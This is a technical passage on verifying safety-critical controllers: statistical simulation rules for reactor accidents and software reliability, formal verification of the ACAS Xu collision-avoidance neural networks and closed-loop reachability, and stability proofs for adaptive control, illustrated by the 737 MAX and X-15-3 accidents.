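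Simulation alone can't easily verify every starting state in a region, because two runs that start close together may end far apart. Engineers need a limit on how fast runs can separate before they can draw conclusions about the cases between them. In a small example from *Dynamic System Stability Verification Using Numerical Simulator* (Kim, 2023), the general limit allows the gap to grow by a factor of about three million in 20 seconds, which is too loose to be useful. Kim gets a tighter limit by assuming that the loop is exponentially stable, meaning that the error shrinks at least as fast as some fixed exponential curve. A finite number of runs can then guarantee stability for a continuous range of starting states, but the assumption already includes most of what engineers would want to prove.

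Quindlen and colleagues train a statistical model on the labelled runs to predict where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies. They then choose the next runs where the results should change that estimate most. This reduces the number of runs needed, but they point out that a statistical prediction is weaker than a proof.

### The 59-run rule for reactor accidents

Reactor engineers need simulation for accidents that nobody can stage in a full-size plant. In a *loss-of-coolant accident*, a pipe breaks and water escapes from around the core. The fuel still produces heat after shutdown, so the emergency cooling system has to cover it with water again before it overheats. Simulation programs called accident codes divide the plant into many small volumes and calculate, step by step, how water, steam and heat move between them.

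US regulations limit the temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, to 2,200°F (1,204°C). At such temperatures the zirconium in the cladding reacts quickly with steam. The reaction releases more heat and makes the metal brittle, so the tubes may break when cold water reaches them.

The original rules, from the 1970s, made engineers use pessimistic assumptions. Since 1988 the NRC has also accepted *best-estimate* calculations, in which engineers use the most realistic model they have and account for its uncertainty. They must show a high probability that the highest cladding temperature stays below the limit, and NRC guidance accepts 95 percent. Engineers give each uncertain input, such as the heat from the fuel or the flow through the break, a probability distribution. Each run draws one value for every input and calculates the highest cladding temperature.

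Let T be the temperature that 95 percent of all possible runs stay below. A random run has a 0.95 chance of staying below T, so n independent runs all stay below it with probability 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.051 for 58 runs and 0.0485 for 59, so the hottest of 59 runs has more than a 95 percent chance of being above T. If that run stays below 1204 °C, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that T does too. This method applies a formula that the American statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

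The required number of runs is the same for five uncertain inputs or fifty, which makes the rule convenient for codes that take hours to run. The rule still allows up to 5 percent of cases to exceed the limit, by any amount. The 95 percent confidence is how often the procedure would give a correct bound if engineers used it many times. It accounts for chance in the choice of runs, but not for a wrong input distribution or a mistake in the code.

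Engineers also have to set the number of runs in advance. Suppose that 6 percent of cases exceed the limit, so the plant should fail a 59-run test. It would pass by luck only 2.6 percent of the time. But if engineers could repeat the test up to 20 times and report only a set of runs that passed, the chance would rise to 41 percent.

Good plants can also fail this test. If only 1 percent of cases exceed the limit, at least one of the 59 runs will do so 45 percent of the time. Engineers can instead make 93 runs and use the second-highest temperature, which gives the same guarantee. The same plant then fails the test only 24 percent of the time.

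### The statistical ceiling

A claim that a limit holds in 95 percent of cases may be enough for an accident that is itself very unlikely, but it would be far too weak for a flight control computer in daily use or a shutdown system that must work on almost every demand. The same calculation gives the number of trials needed for stronger claims. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the probability that it survives n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. This probability equals 0.05 when np is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n.

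Weiser chose 3,000 runs to show a probability below one in a thousand, which matches the bound of 3/n for n runs. To show that a protection system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure. If each takes ten minutes on the real computer, the tests take about seven months, or less with several computers. So 10⁻⁴, which ONR regards as the best justifiable claim for a computer-based system, is close to the limit of practical testing. A single failure would raise the number of demands needed to about 47,000, and if engineers then corrected the software, they would have a new program to test.

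Demonstrating the aircraft figure of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish reliability at this level. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, do not remove the need for excessive testing.

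Adding a second, separately written program doesn't avoid the problem. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, independent failures would coincide only once in ten billion hours. But if one in a thousand of the first program's failures coincides with a failure of the second, both fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Engineers would again need billions of hours of testing to rule this out. Butler and Finelli make this objection to software fault tolerance in general, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

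Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini have also framed the argument in terms of belief. Suppose that engineers know nothing about a program's failure rate and initially treat every rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the program survives another s hours is t/(t + s), which is one half when s = t. Judging by the tests alone, a program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another year.

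Engineers can usually combine tests with other evidence, such as proofs, reviews and experience with similar systems. Suppose this evidence convinces them that there is a 90 percent chance that a protection system has no faults, and that otherwise it fails, on average, at least once in 10,000 demands. About 7,500 demands without a failure would then reduce the probability that it fails this often from 10 to 5 percent, so they need only a quarter of the 30,000 tests.

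The weak point is the starting figure of 90 percent, because nobody can measure whether it is right, and engineers who started at 95 percent would need no tests at all. The calculation also doesn't help much with the aircraft limit, since it still requires about 750 million hours.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more favourable to quantification. He argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, which is about life-critical software with extremely low permitted failure rates. Testing can show whether a shutdown system meets a required failure probability of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ per demand, so there is little reason not to measure it.

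### Checking the simulator against experiment

These numbers describe the simulator. To check how well the model matches a real aircraft, engineers record a manoeuvre in flight, feed the same inputs to the model and compare its motion with the aircraft's. They then repeat the comparison on flights they did not use to adjust the model, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any record.

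The controller can hide the simulator's errors in this comparison. In the worked loop, where x' = x + u + d, suppose the target is zero and the true coefficient of x is 1.5, but the simulator uses 1. With the controller on, a deviation of 1 shrinks in half a second to 0.17 in reality and 0.14 in the simulator. With the controller off, a deviation of 1 grows in two seconds to 20 in reality but only 7.4 in the simulator. Engineers therefore also feed the recorded movements of the control surfaces into the airframe model without the controller. If the aircraft is unstable, they have to compare short stretches of the recording, because tiny errors soon grow large.

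A good match between simulation and experiment supports the model only under the conditions tested. The GARTEUR fighter model used data from wind tunnels and from flights of an unpowered scale model dropped from the air. It left out the effects of air compression that appear as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so simulations near that speed would all have contained the same error, however many were run.

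Reactor engineers can't compare their codes with a full-scale accident, so they use small experiments on single effects, such as the cooling of a hot rod by steam, and larger ones in scaled-down plants. Between 1978 and 1985, researchers in Idaho ran loss-of-coolant experiments in LOFT, a small reactor built for the purpose. Such tests show whether the parts of a code work together, but their results are hard to scale up. In a vessel half as tall, water falls the full height in less time, while the fuel rods may heat up as fast as before. Engineers therefore have to show that the most important effects keep the right proportions in the experiment, and they include any remaining doubt in the uncertainty of the code's inputs.

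### The Boeing 737 MAX simulator tests

Even a realistic simulator can't show the effects of a failure that engineers leave out of the test. On the 737 MAX, a system called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. In October 2018, and again in March 2019, a faulty sensor on a 737 MAX gave falsely high angle-of-attack readings. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

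Boeing had used a simulator to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described these tests in September 2019. Boeing's engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would have, without simulating a cause for the activation. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier. Boeing assumed that crews would recognise the problem and correct it.

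A false angle-of-attack reading can also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and trigger alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing had not simulated the false reading, so its pilots experienced none of these warnings. The accident crews faced several warnings while MCAS was pushing the nose down, and they did not react as Boeing had assumed.

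Repeating the test 59 or 30,000 times would not have revealed this. The statistical rules apply to cases engineers draw from a chosen set, and a false sensor reading was not in the set. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to consider how all the alerts a failure can cause would affect the pilots' response.

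## Can a neural network controller be formally verified?

Engineers can formally verify a neural network controller if the network is small and its inputs are a few physical quantities, such as speeds and distances. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. In 2017 researchers proved several properties of the neural networks in an early prototype. Five years later, another team found that the same prototype could steer a drone into a collision with the aircraft it was meant to avoid. The results don't conflict, because the proofs covered single decisions by a network and the collisions came from many decisions in a row.

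### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu started as a large table. Its designers calculated a score in advance for each possible advisory in each kind of encounter, so in flight the computer only had to look up the scores and choose the best advisory. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older avionics, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores.

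The system has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the intruder's heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The researchers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time. Each network takes the other five inputs and has six layers of 50 units. Splitting the table this way made the networks small enough to run as fast as a table lookup.

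A network of this size has 13,305 adjustable numbers. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks take up about 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes saving space without networks, by storing the tables as chains of yes-or-no questions that share their repeated parts.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote properties for the networks and proved several of them, including that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away and never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, a small change would not alter the advisory. Each property gives ranges for the inputs and a condition on the scores, so a tool can search those ranges for an input that breaks the condition.

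### Splitting a network into cases

The units in these networks are *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Two such units are enough to make a controller that responds to a tracking error e but limits its own command u:

a = max(0, e)

b = max(0, e − 1)

u = a − b

Suppose that e can be anything from −1 to 3, and engineers want to prove that u never exceeds 1. Each unit is either off (zero) or on (positive), which gives four cases:

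| Unit a | Unit b | Errors for which this happens | Command u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | e, so at most 1 |
| On | On | 1 to 3 | e − (e − 1) = 1 |
| Off | On | None | None |

The network is linear within each case, so standard methods for linear inequalities can check it exactly. The command never exceeds 1, which proves the property.

Each extra unit can double the number of cases. One ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many for a tool to try. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, avoids most of the splitting into cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, by treating the values before and after each ReLU as two separate variables. At first these values may not fit the ReLU function. The tool corrects them one unit at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases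 only when the corrections fail. Earlier tools had handled only very small networks, for example with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

Katz and colleagues also showed that the verification problem is *NP-complete*, even for simple properties. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network once. But no known method always finds a counterexample quickly when there is one, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Every exact tool will therefore probably be very slow on some networks.

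This result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular controller is hard to verify. Engineers can also design a network to make verification easier. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) did this for a spacecraft-docking controller in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, reducing its two hidden layers from 256 units each to 20. NP-completeness also applies only to tools that must always give a definite answer, so a tool that may answer "unknown" can be fast on every network.

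### Bound propagation

*Bound propagation* is a fast method of this kind. Like abstract interpretation, it passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. In the example above, e lies between −1 and 3, so a lies between 0 and 3, and b between 0 and 2. The command u = a − b then lies between −2 and 3. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that u stays below 1, because the calculation allows a to be 3 while b is 0, which never happens.

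Better tools bound each unit with straight lines that depend on e. Over this range, a is never above 0.75(e + 1), and b is never below 0.75(e − 1). Subtracting one from the other gives

u ≤ 0.75(e + 1) − 0.75(e − 1) = 1.5

The bound has fallen from 3 to 1.5 because the tool now takes into account that a and b depend on the same error. To reach 1, it splits the input range at e = 1. Below that point, b is zero and a is at most 0.5(e + 1), which is never more than 1. Above it, a is exactly e and b is e − 1, so u is 1. Two pieces are enough here, but a larger network may need millions.

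The leading tool of this type is alpha-beta-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. The tool also accepts formulas that combine a network with the plant's equations, so engineers can use it to check conditions on the closed loop, including those for Lyapunov functions.

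Alpha-beta-CROWN won the 2026 edition of an annual competition for neural network verifiers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Eleven teams entered 13 tools, compared with eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing. The eight highest-placed tools all ran on machines with graphics processors.

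The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, but also VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, around 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. This comparison makes the tools look somewhat more capable than they are, because verifying an image classifier typically means checking whether small changes to one particular image can change its label. A property of a controller usually covers a much larger part of the possible inputs.

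### From one decision to a whole encounter

One of the original ACAS Xu properties is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy this and still cause a collision by commanding the turn too late or reversing it a few seconds later. To rule this out, engineers have to analyse the closed loop, including how the drone moves after each advisory.

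In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the complete system avoids collisions. To make the task as easy for the system as they could, they assumed perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a collision as the aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation.

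One method rounds the state of the encounter before passing it to the network (positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees). The network then gives only one answer for each cell of this grid, so a tool can find out everything it does by running it once per cell, regardless of the number of layers or the type of unit.

The search starts from the collisions and works backwards:

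1. Divide all the possible collision states into cells. There were 1,267,200 of them, counting the different previous advisories.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This calculation is exact, because the drone turns at a constant rate between advisories.
3. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states in which they really issue the advisory that leads to the collision.
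4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none are left, that collision can't happen. If the trail leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, it describes a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

Bak and Tran found such encounters within a minute. When they replayed the encounters without rounding, the aircraft also collided under the original networks.

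In one case, a fast intruder comes into range and the system commands a turn immediately, but the drone is too slow to get away. This may be a fault in the system's range, and the original table might have failed too. A second case is harder to excuse, because the drone is already moving out of the path of an intruder catching up from behind when the system turns it back in. In a third, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. The direction to the intruder is then passing directly behind the drone, so the input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees although the direction has barely changed. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

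Bak and Tran proved safety for a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. That is about 590 to 710 knots, faster than an airliner cruises, so the result is of little use for most drones. The result also applies only to the system with rounding. The model checks for collisions once a second, and two aircraft approaching each other at up to 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. They say the method can be extended to cover the time between checks.

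Simulation would have revealed that the system was unsafe, but not the full range of conditions in which it was unsafe. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters at constant vertical separation time, and about one in 90,000 ended in a collision. The drone never flew faster than 452 feet per second in these collisions, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882. When the aircraft were also climbing or descending relative to each other, another 150 million runs produced only about seven collisions.

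Engineers could build the rounding into the drone so that the proof would apply to the system that flies. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier, though it would usually make control slightly worse. The network would then behave like a large lookup table again, without needing as much memory as a table does.

### Why reachable sets grow

Most tools for closed loops work forwards from a set of possible starting states. At each step, they calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach next. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps calculated.

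The calculated sets of possible states usually grow faster than the true sets. Suppose that a plant obeys x_next = x + u, and the network's command is exactly u = −0.5x, so the state halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A simple tool adds these two ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5 for x_next, because it doesn't track that u is negative whenever x is positive. After ten steps, the calculated range is ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

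Engineers can reduce this error by splitting the starting set, or by calculating several steps together to preserve the link between state and command. Both methods take more computing time, and neither lets the tool calculate infinitely many steps.

An invariant solves this problem. In the example, engineers can use a network verifier to check whether x + u is between −1 and 1 whenever x is. If so, the range is an invariant. The proof needs only one step of the loop, so errors don't accumulate.

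Finding an invariant for a real plant is the hard part. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) takes it from existing control theory, using a method called VerSAILLE. The method starts with a *control envelope*, which specifies the safe commands in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying the envelope keeps the plant safe. It then converts the envelope into a property of the network and checks that property with a network verifier.

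*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of an envelope, for a car approaching a stop sign. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate until its next decision only if it could still stop in time afterwards. Suppose it is moving at 20 metres per second, can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 5, and makes a decision every half second. If it accelerated for half a second, it would travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second. It would then need 44.1 metres to stop, so it may accelerate only if the sign is at least 54.35 metres away. If a verifier shows that the network always brakes at shorter distances, and obeys the same rule at every other speed, the car will never pass the sign, however long it drives.

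Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to neural networks that make aircraft climb or descend to avoid collisions. They proved that the networks were safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. In others the networks were unsafe, and the method listed all the regions of states where the networks broke the rule.

Verification can be divided between a proof assistant and a network verifier, as an example from medicine shows. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verified a network that chooses doses of an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high concentrations. Their rule is that the concentration already in the blood, plus the peak that the new dose will add, must stay below the safe limit. They proved in a proof assistant that following this rule prevents an overdose for any number of doses. The network verifier then only had to check that the network follows the rule,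 which they had simplified until it was linear in the dose because their tools could not handle anything more complicated.

Mandal and colleagues used similar reasoning for their spacecraft. Their method, *k-induction*, involves assuming that a condition has held for k steps in a row, starting from any state, and proving that it also holds at the next. They used it to show that the spacecraft eventually reaches its docking position, and used a Lyapunov-type certificate to show that a controller stays safe. Several methods based on reachable sets failed on the same problem. The researchers had reduced the starting distance from 150 metres to 5.

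### Closed-loop results in 2026

Proofs that cover unlimited time need an invariant or an envelope, and engineers often have neither, so research on reachable sets has continued. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward calculations. Its tool works forwards from the starting states for most of the time period, and backwards from the unsafe states for the last few steps. If the two sets don't meet, and no earlier forward set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole period. Each set covers only some of the steps, so it has less time to grow.

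They tested this on a moving cart, a simplified car and the attitude of an aircraft, modelled as a rigid body with six state variables. The networks had learned to imitate a conventional controller. The table gives the computing time in seconds for the largest network in each test. "Avoid" means proving that the system never enters an unsafe state, and "reach" means proving that it arrives at its goal.

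| System | Steps | Forward only (both properties) | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 20 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Car | 50 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Aircraft attitude | 10 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

The forward method proves both properties in a single calculation, but FABRIC needs a separate one for each. FABRIC is still almost four times as fast in total for the car, but it takes about twice as long for the aircraft. If engineers only need to show that the aircraft avoids unsafe states, FABRIC is faster.

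Even the faster of the two methods took about two hours to prove both properties for ten steps of the aircraft's motion. Cutting the number of neurons to a quarter made the forward calculation only 3 percent faster, which suggests that the aircraft's equations of motion took up most of the time. For the car, the same reduction more than halved the time.

### Rounding errors

Most of these proofs treat the network as a formula in exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right but 1 when the subtraction is done first. A network adds up thousands of products, and two computers may add them in different orders. The differences are normally tiny, but they can reverse the decision when two advisories have almost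 the same score.

The verifier also rounds its own calculations, so it can accept a false property. Bak and Tran's method avoids both problems by running the network, provided that the drone's computer rounds the same way as theirs.

Rounding also makes it hard to judge whether a counterexample is real. Until 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke a property only if a small tolerance was allowed. Suppose an output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.99995. One tool could correctly prove the property while another reported a counterexample close enough to count, and the judges would have to accept both answers.

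The new rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted range. The judges then run the network on that input in one fixed version of a standard program. If the output clearly breaks the property, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that claimed a proof aren't penalized. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the judging repeatable but doesn't settle what would happen on a different computer.

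Aircraft engineers can't leave open whether the proof still holds after rounding. They could prove the property with a margin and then show that rounding errors on the aircraft's computer can't exceed it, as with the invariants of ordinary control code.

### Networks that use camera images

The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write down exactly which encounters a property covers. They can't do the same for camera images, because there is no mathematical definition of what a runway looks like. Fulton and colleagues note that it is difficult even to define correctness for a vision system.

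Engineers can still check robustness around a given image, but this doesn't show whether the original output was right, and it doesn't cover fog or a runway that wasn't in the training data. Bak and Tran's rounding method doesn't help either, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 20 values per input, five inputs give 3.2 million cells, and ten give about 10 trillion.

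In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) leave the camera image out of the proof. They assume that the position reported by the camera and its network is within a fixed bound of the true position. They then calculate whether the worst errors within that bound could make the vehicle unsafe, for instance an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline while taxiing.

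The error bound can always be made large enough to include every error that will occur, but a larger bound makes it harder to prove anything. If a position estimate from the camera might be off by 10 metres, no controller can guarantee that an aircraft stays within 5 metres of the centreline. Engineers therefore need a realistic bound, which they have to estimate from images they have collected. An unusual image in service could cause an error larger than the bound, and the proof would no longer apply.

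## Can stability be proved for a controller that learns?

Engineers can prove that some learning controllers are stable, but the proof depends on when the learning happens. An *adaptive* controller keeps adjusting itself while it operates, so the proof has to cover the adjustment rule as well as the plant. A neural network that engineers train beforehand and then freeze is a fixed controller with a very long formula. Proving it stable requires a computer to check that certain inequalities hold at every state. Both kinds of proof need equations for the plant, and adaptive controllers can be especially sensitive to whatever those equations leave out.

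### A proof that covers the learning

Suppose that engineers don't know the plant's numbers. The controlled quantity obeys

x' = cx + bu

where c and b are unknown, except that b is positive. (In the worked loop, both were 1.) In *model reference adaptive control*, engineers first write down how they want the loop to respond:

m' = −am + ar

Here r is the target and a is a positive number that they choose. The value m moves smoothly towards r, and x should follow m, so the tracking error is now e = x − m. The controller is

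u = k₁x + k₂r

With c = b = 1 and a = 4, gains of −5 and 4 would make the plant behave exactly like the model. The controller doesn't have these values, so let p₁ and p₂ be the differences between its gains and the correct ones. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives

e' = −ae + b(p₁x + p₂r)

The first term shrinks the error, and the second is the effect of the wrong gains. The controller adjusts its gains by the rule

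k₁' = −γex, and k₂' = −γer

where γ sets how fast it learns. If e and x are both positive, for example, x is too high and a smaller k₁ would reduce the command, so the rule lowers k₁.

The Lyapunov function has to include the gain errors, because they change too:

V = e²/2 + (b/2γ)(p₁² + p₂²)

The correct gains are constant, so p₁ and p₂ change at the same rates as k₁ and k₂. Therefore

V' = −ae² + be(p₁x + p₂r) − be(p₁x + p₂r) = −ae²

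The rule has this form because it makes the unknown terms cancel. The controller can follow it without knowing b, c or the correct gains.

V can't fall below zero, so the total of ae² over all future time is at most the starting value of V. This limit alone would allow ever shorter spikes in the error, but V also keeps e and the gains bounded, so e can't change fast enough to produce them. The error must therefore go to zero, a step known as Barbalat's lemma. *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), a lecture course by a Boeing engineer, covers the lemma, then one-state systems like this one, then larger ones.

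The gains need not reach their correct values, because V' does not contain p₁ or p₂. Suppose the target is zero, x starts at 1, k₁ starts at 0 and γ is 1. The equations then keep x² + (1 + k₁)² equal to 2 throughout. The error first grows to 1.41, because the plant is unstable and k₁ is not yet negative enough to stabilize it. The error then shrinks to zero, and k₁ settles at −2.41 instead of −5 because the gains change only while there is an error. The loop would then correct a small new error at a rate of about 1.4 per second, rather than the intended 4.

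Faster learning reduces the initial growth. With γ = 100, the error peaks at 1.005, but k₁ ends at −11.05, more than twice the correct value. The proof holds for both settings, but it assumes that there is no delay. With a feedback gain of 11, the system stays stable only for delays up to 0.13 seconds, compared with 0.28 seconds for a gain of 5.

### Disturbances and neglected dynamics

A constant disturbance can make the gains drift without limit. With a disturbance d, V' becomes −ae² + ed. For a = 4 and d = 0.5, V can rise whenever the error e is between 0 and 0.125. Because e is small in that range, the growth in V comes from the gain errors.

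Suppose that the target is zero, γ is 1 and k₁ starts at its correct value of −5. The disturbance keeps the error from reaching zero, so the rule k₁' = −x² keeps lowering k₁, to about −15 after an hour and about −31 after ten hours. In the equations this does no harm, and the error shrinks as the feedback gets stronger. But if the measurements arrive 0.1 seconds late, the loop becomes unstable when k₁ falls below −15.1, after about an hour of apparently excellent performance. The oscillation makes x² larger, so k₁ falls even faster, and the rule cannot raise it.

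Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that this was a general weakness of the adaptive methods of the time. They considered fast plant dynamics that the designers had left out of the model and disturbances that the controller can't measure. In the equations for the tracking and gain errors, they found two operations with infinite gain, which means that a bounded input can produce an unbounded output. Even without a disturbance, a target that oscillates at certain frequencies can make the controller's gains grow until the omitted dynamics make the loop unstable.

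The earlier stability proofs were correct, but they assumed that the designers knew the form of the plant's equations and lacked only the numbers in them. No real plant meets that assumption exactly. A journal published the work two years later under the same title (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), and an editor noted that it had already "spurred much discussion" among adaptive control researchers.

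One remedy is to stop learning when the error is so small that a disturbance could explain it. In the example, the controller would leave its gains alone while the error was within 0.125. Another is to cap the gains. If k₁ must stay between −10 and 0, it can't drift to −15. The cap also restores a bound on the error in the presence of disturbances. The gain error is then at most 5, so V must fall whenever it exceeds its value for e = 0.125 and p₁ = 5. The error therefore ends up no larger than

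√(0.125² + 25/γ)

For γ = 100, this is 0.52, about four times the bound for a fixed controller with the correct gain. The guarantee is weaker because the engineers know less about the plant. They also have to know in advance that the correct gain lies within the cap.

This bound still ignores the delay. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, proved that a smooth version of the cap gives robustness to neglected dynamics, provided the plant is linear and the controller can measure all its state variables. A third remedy, L1 adaptive control, filters the adaptive part of the command so that fast learning does not excite fast dynamics. Researchers tested it in flight on a small unmanned aircraft, using a framework based on the Rohrs counterexample. They added neglected dynamics to the loop, and the loop stayed stable and predictable. These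 tests are good evidence that the remedy works on real hardware, although they covered only the dynamics the researchers chose to add.

A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) dates the first adaptive designs to the 1950s and guaranteed robustness margins for adaptive systems only to recent decades. For much of that time, engineers could prove that an adaptive loop was stable if its equations described the system exactly, but not how much error in those equations it could tolerate.

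### The X-15-3 accident

The best-known adaptive flight controller, Honeywell's MH-96, flew before any of this theory was in place. It was used on X-15-3, the third of three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft. Together, the three made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. The MH-96 was designed to keep its gains as high as possible. It monitored its own output for oscillations at around 0.5 hertz, where instability was expected to appear first. If they exceeded a set level, it lowered the gain, and otherwise it raised it. Pilots generally rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

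On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded X-15-3's controls during the climb. The aircraft drifted off its heading and was pointing 15 degrees to one side when it reached its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. It then entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was then in an inverted dive. The MH-96 entered a limit-cycle oscillation that prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

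In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the X-15 and its MH-96 adaptive controller. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand surface that controls pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted by about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spinning dive while the adaptive gains oscillated. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre was normal in the simulation but excessive on the real flight, and the simulated aircraft, unlike the real one, never recovered from its spin.

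They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design. It has a fixed controller, with gains calculated for ten points along the planned flight, and an adaptive part with capped gains, meant to restore the intended response after a failure. The controller also calculates how much of the tracking error comes from actuators reaching their limits, and learns only from the rest. Without this correction, it would keep raising its gains in response to an error that higher gains could not remove.

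With the same simulated failure, the new controller completed the flight, even though the damaged surface could in effect move only 6 degrees each way instead of 30. Dydek and colleagues concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with it. That claim goes well beyond what the simulation supports, because they had to guess the failure and had designed the adaptive part for exactly this kind of loss of effectiveness. They also based the stability proof on equations linearised around the planned path. The underlying result is that the motion stays bounded if the commands change slowly enough, as Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky show in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*.

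The same researchers, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, were more cautious in a later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), where they asked how the aircraft and controller "might have led" to the crash. Orr, Statler and Barshi gave a broader explanation in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014), using reconstructed flight data. They found that failures in the electrical power, flight control and instruments affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion, and that the cockpit interface's design contributed to the crash. The MH-96 had no stability proof, and a better adaptive law might have helped, but a proof about the control loop would not have corrected what the instruments showed the pilot.

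### From adaptive gains to neural networks

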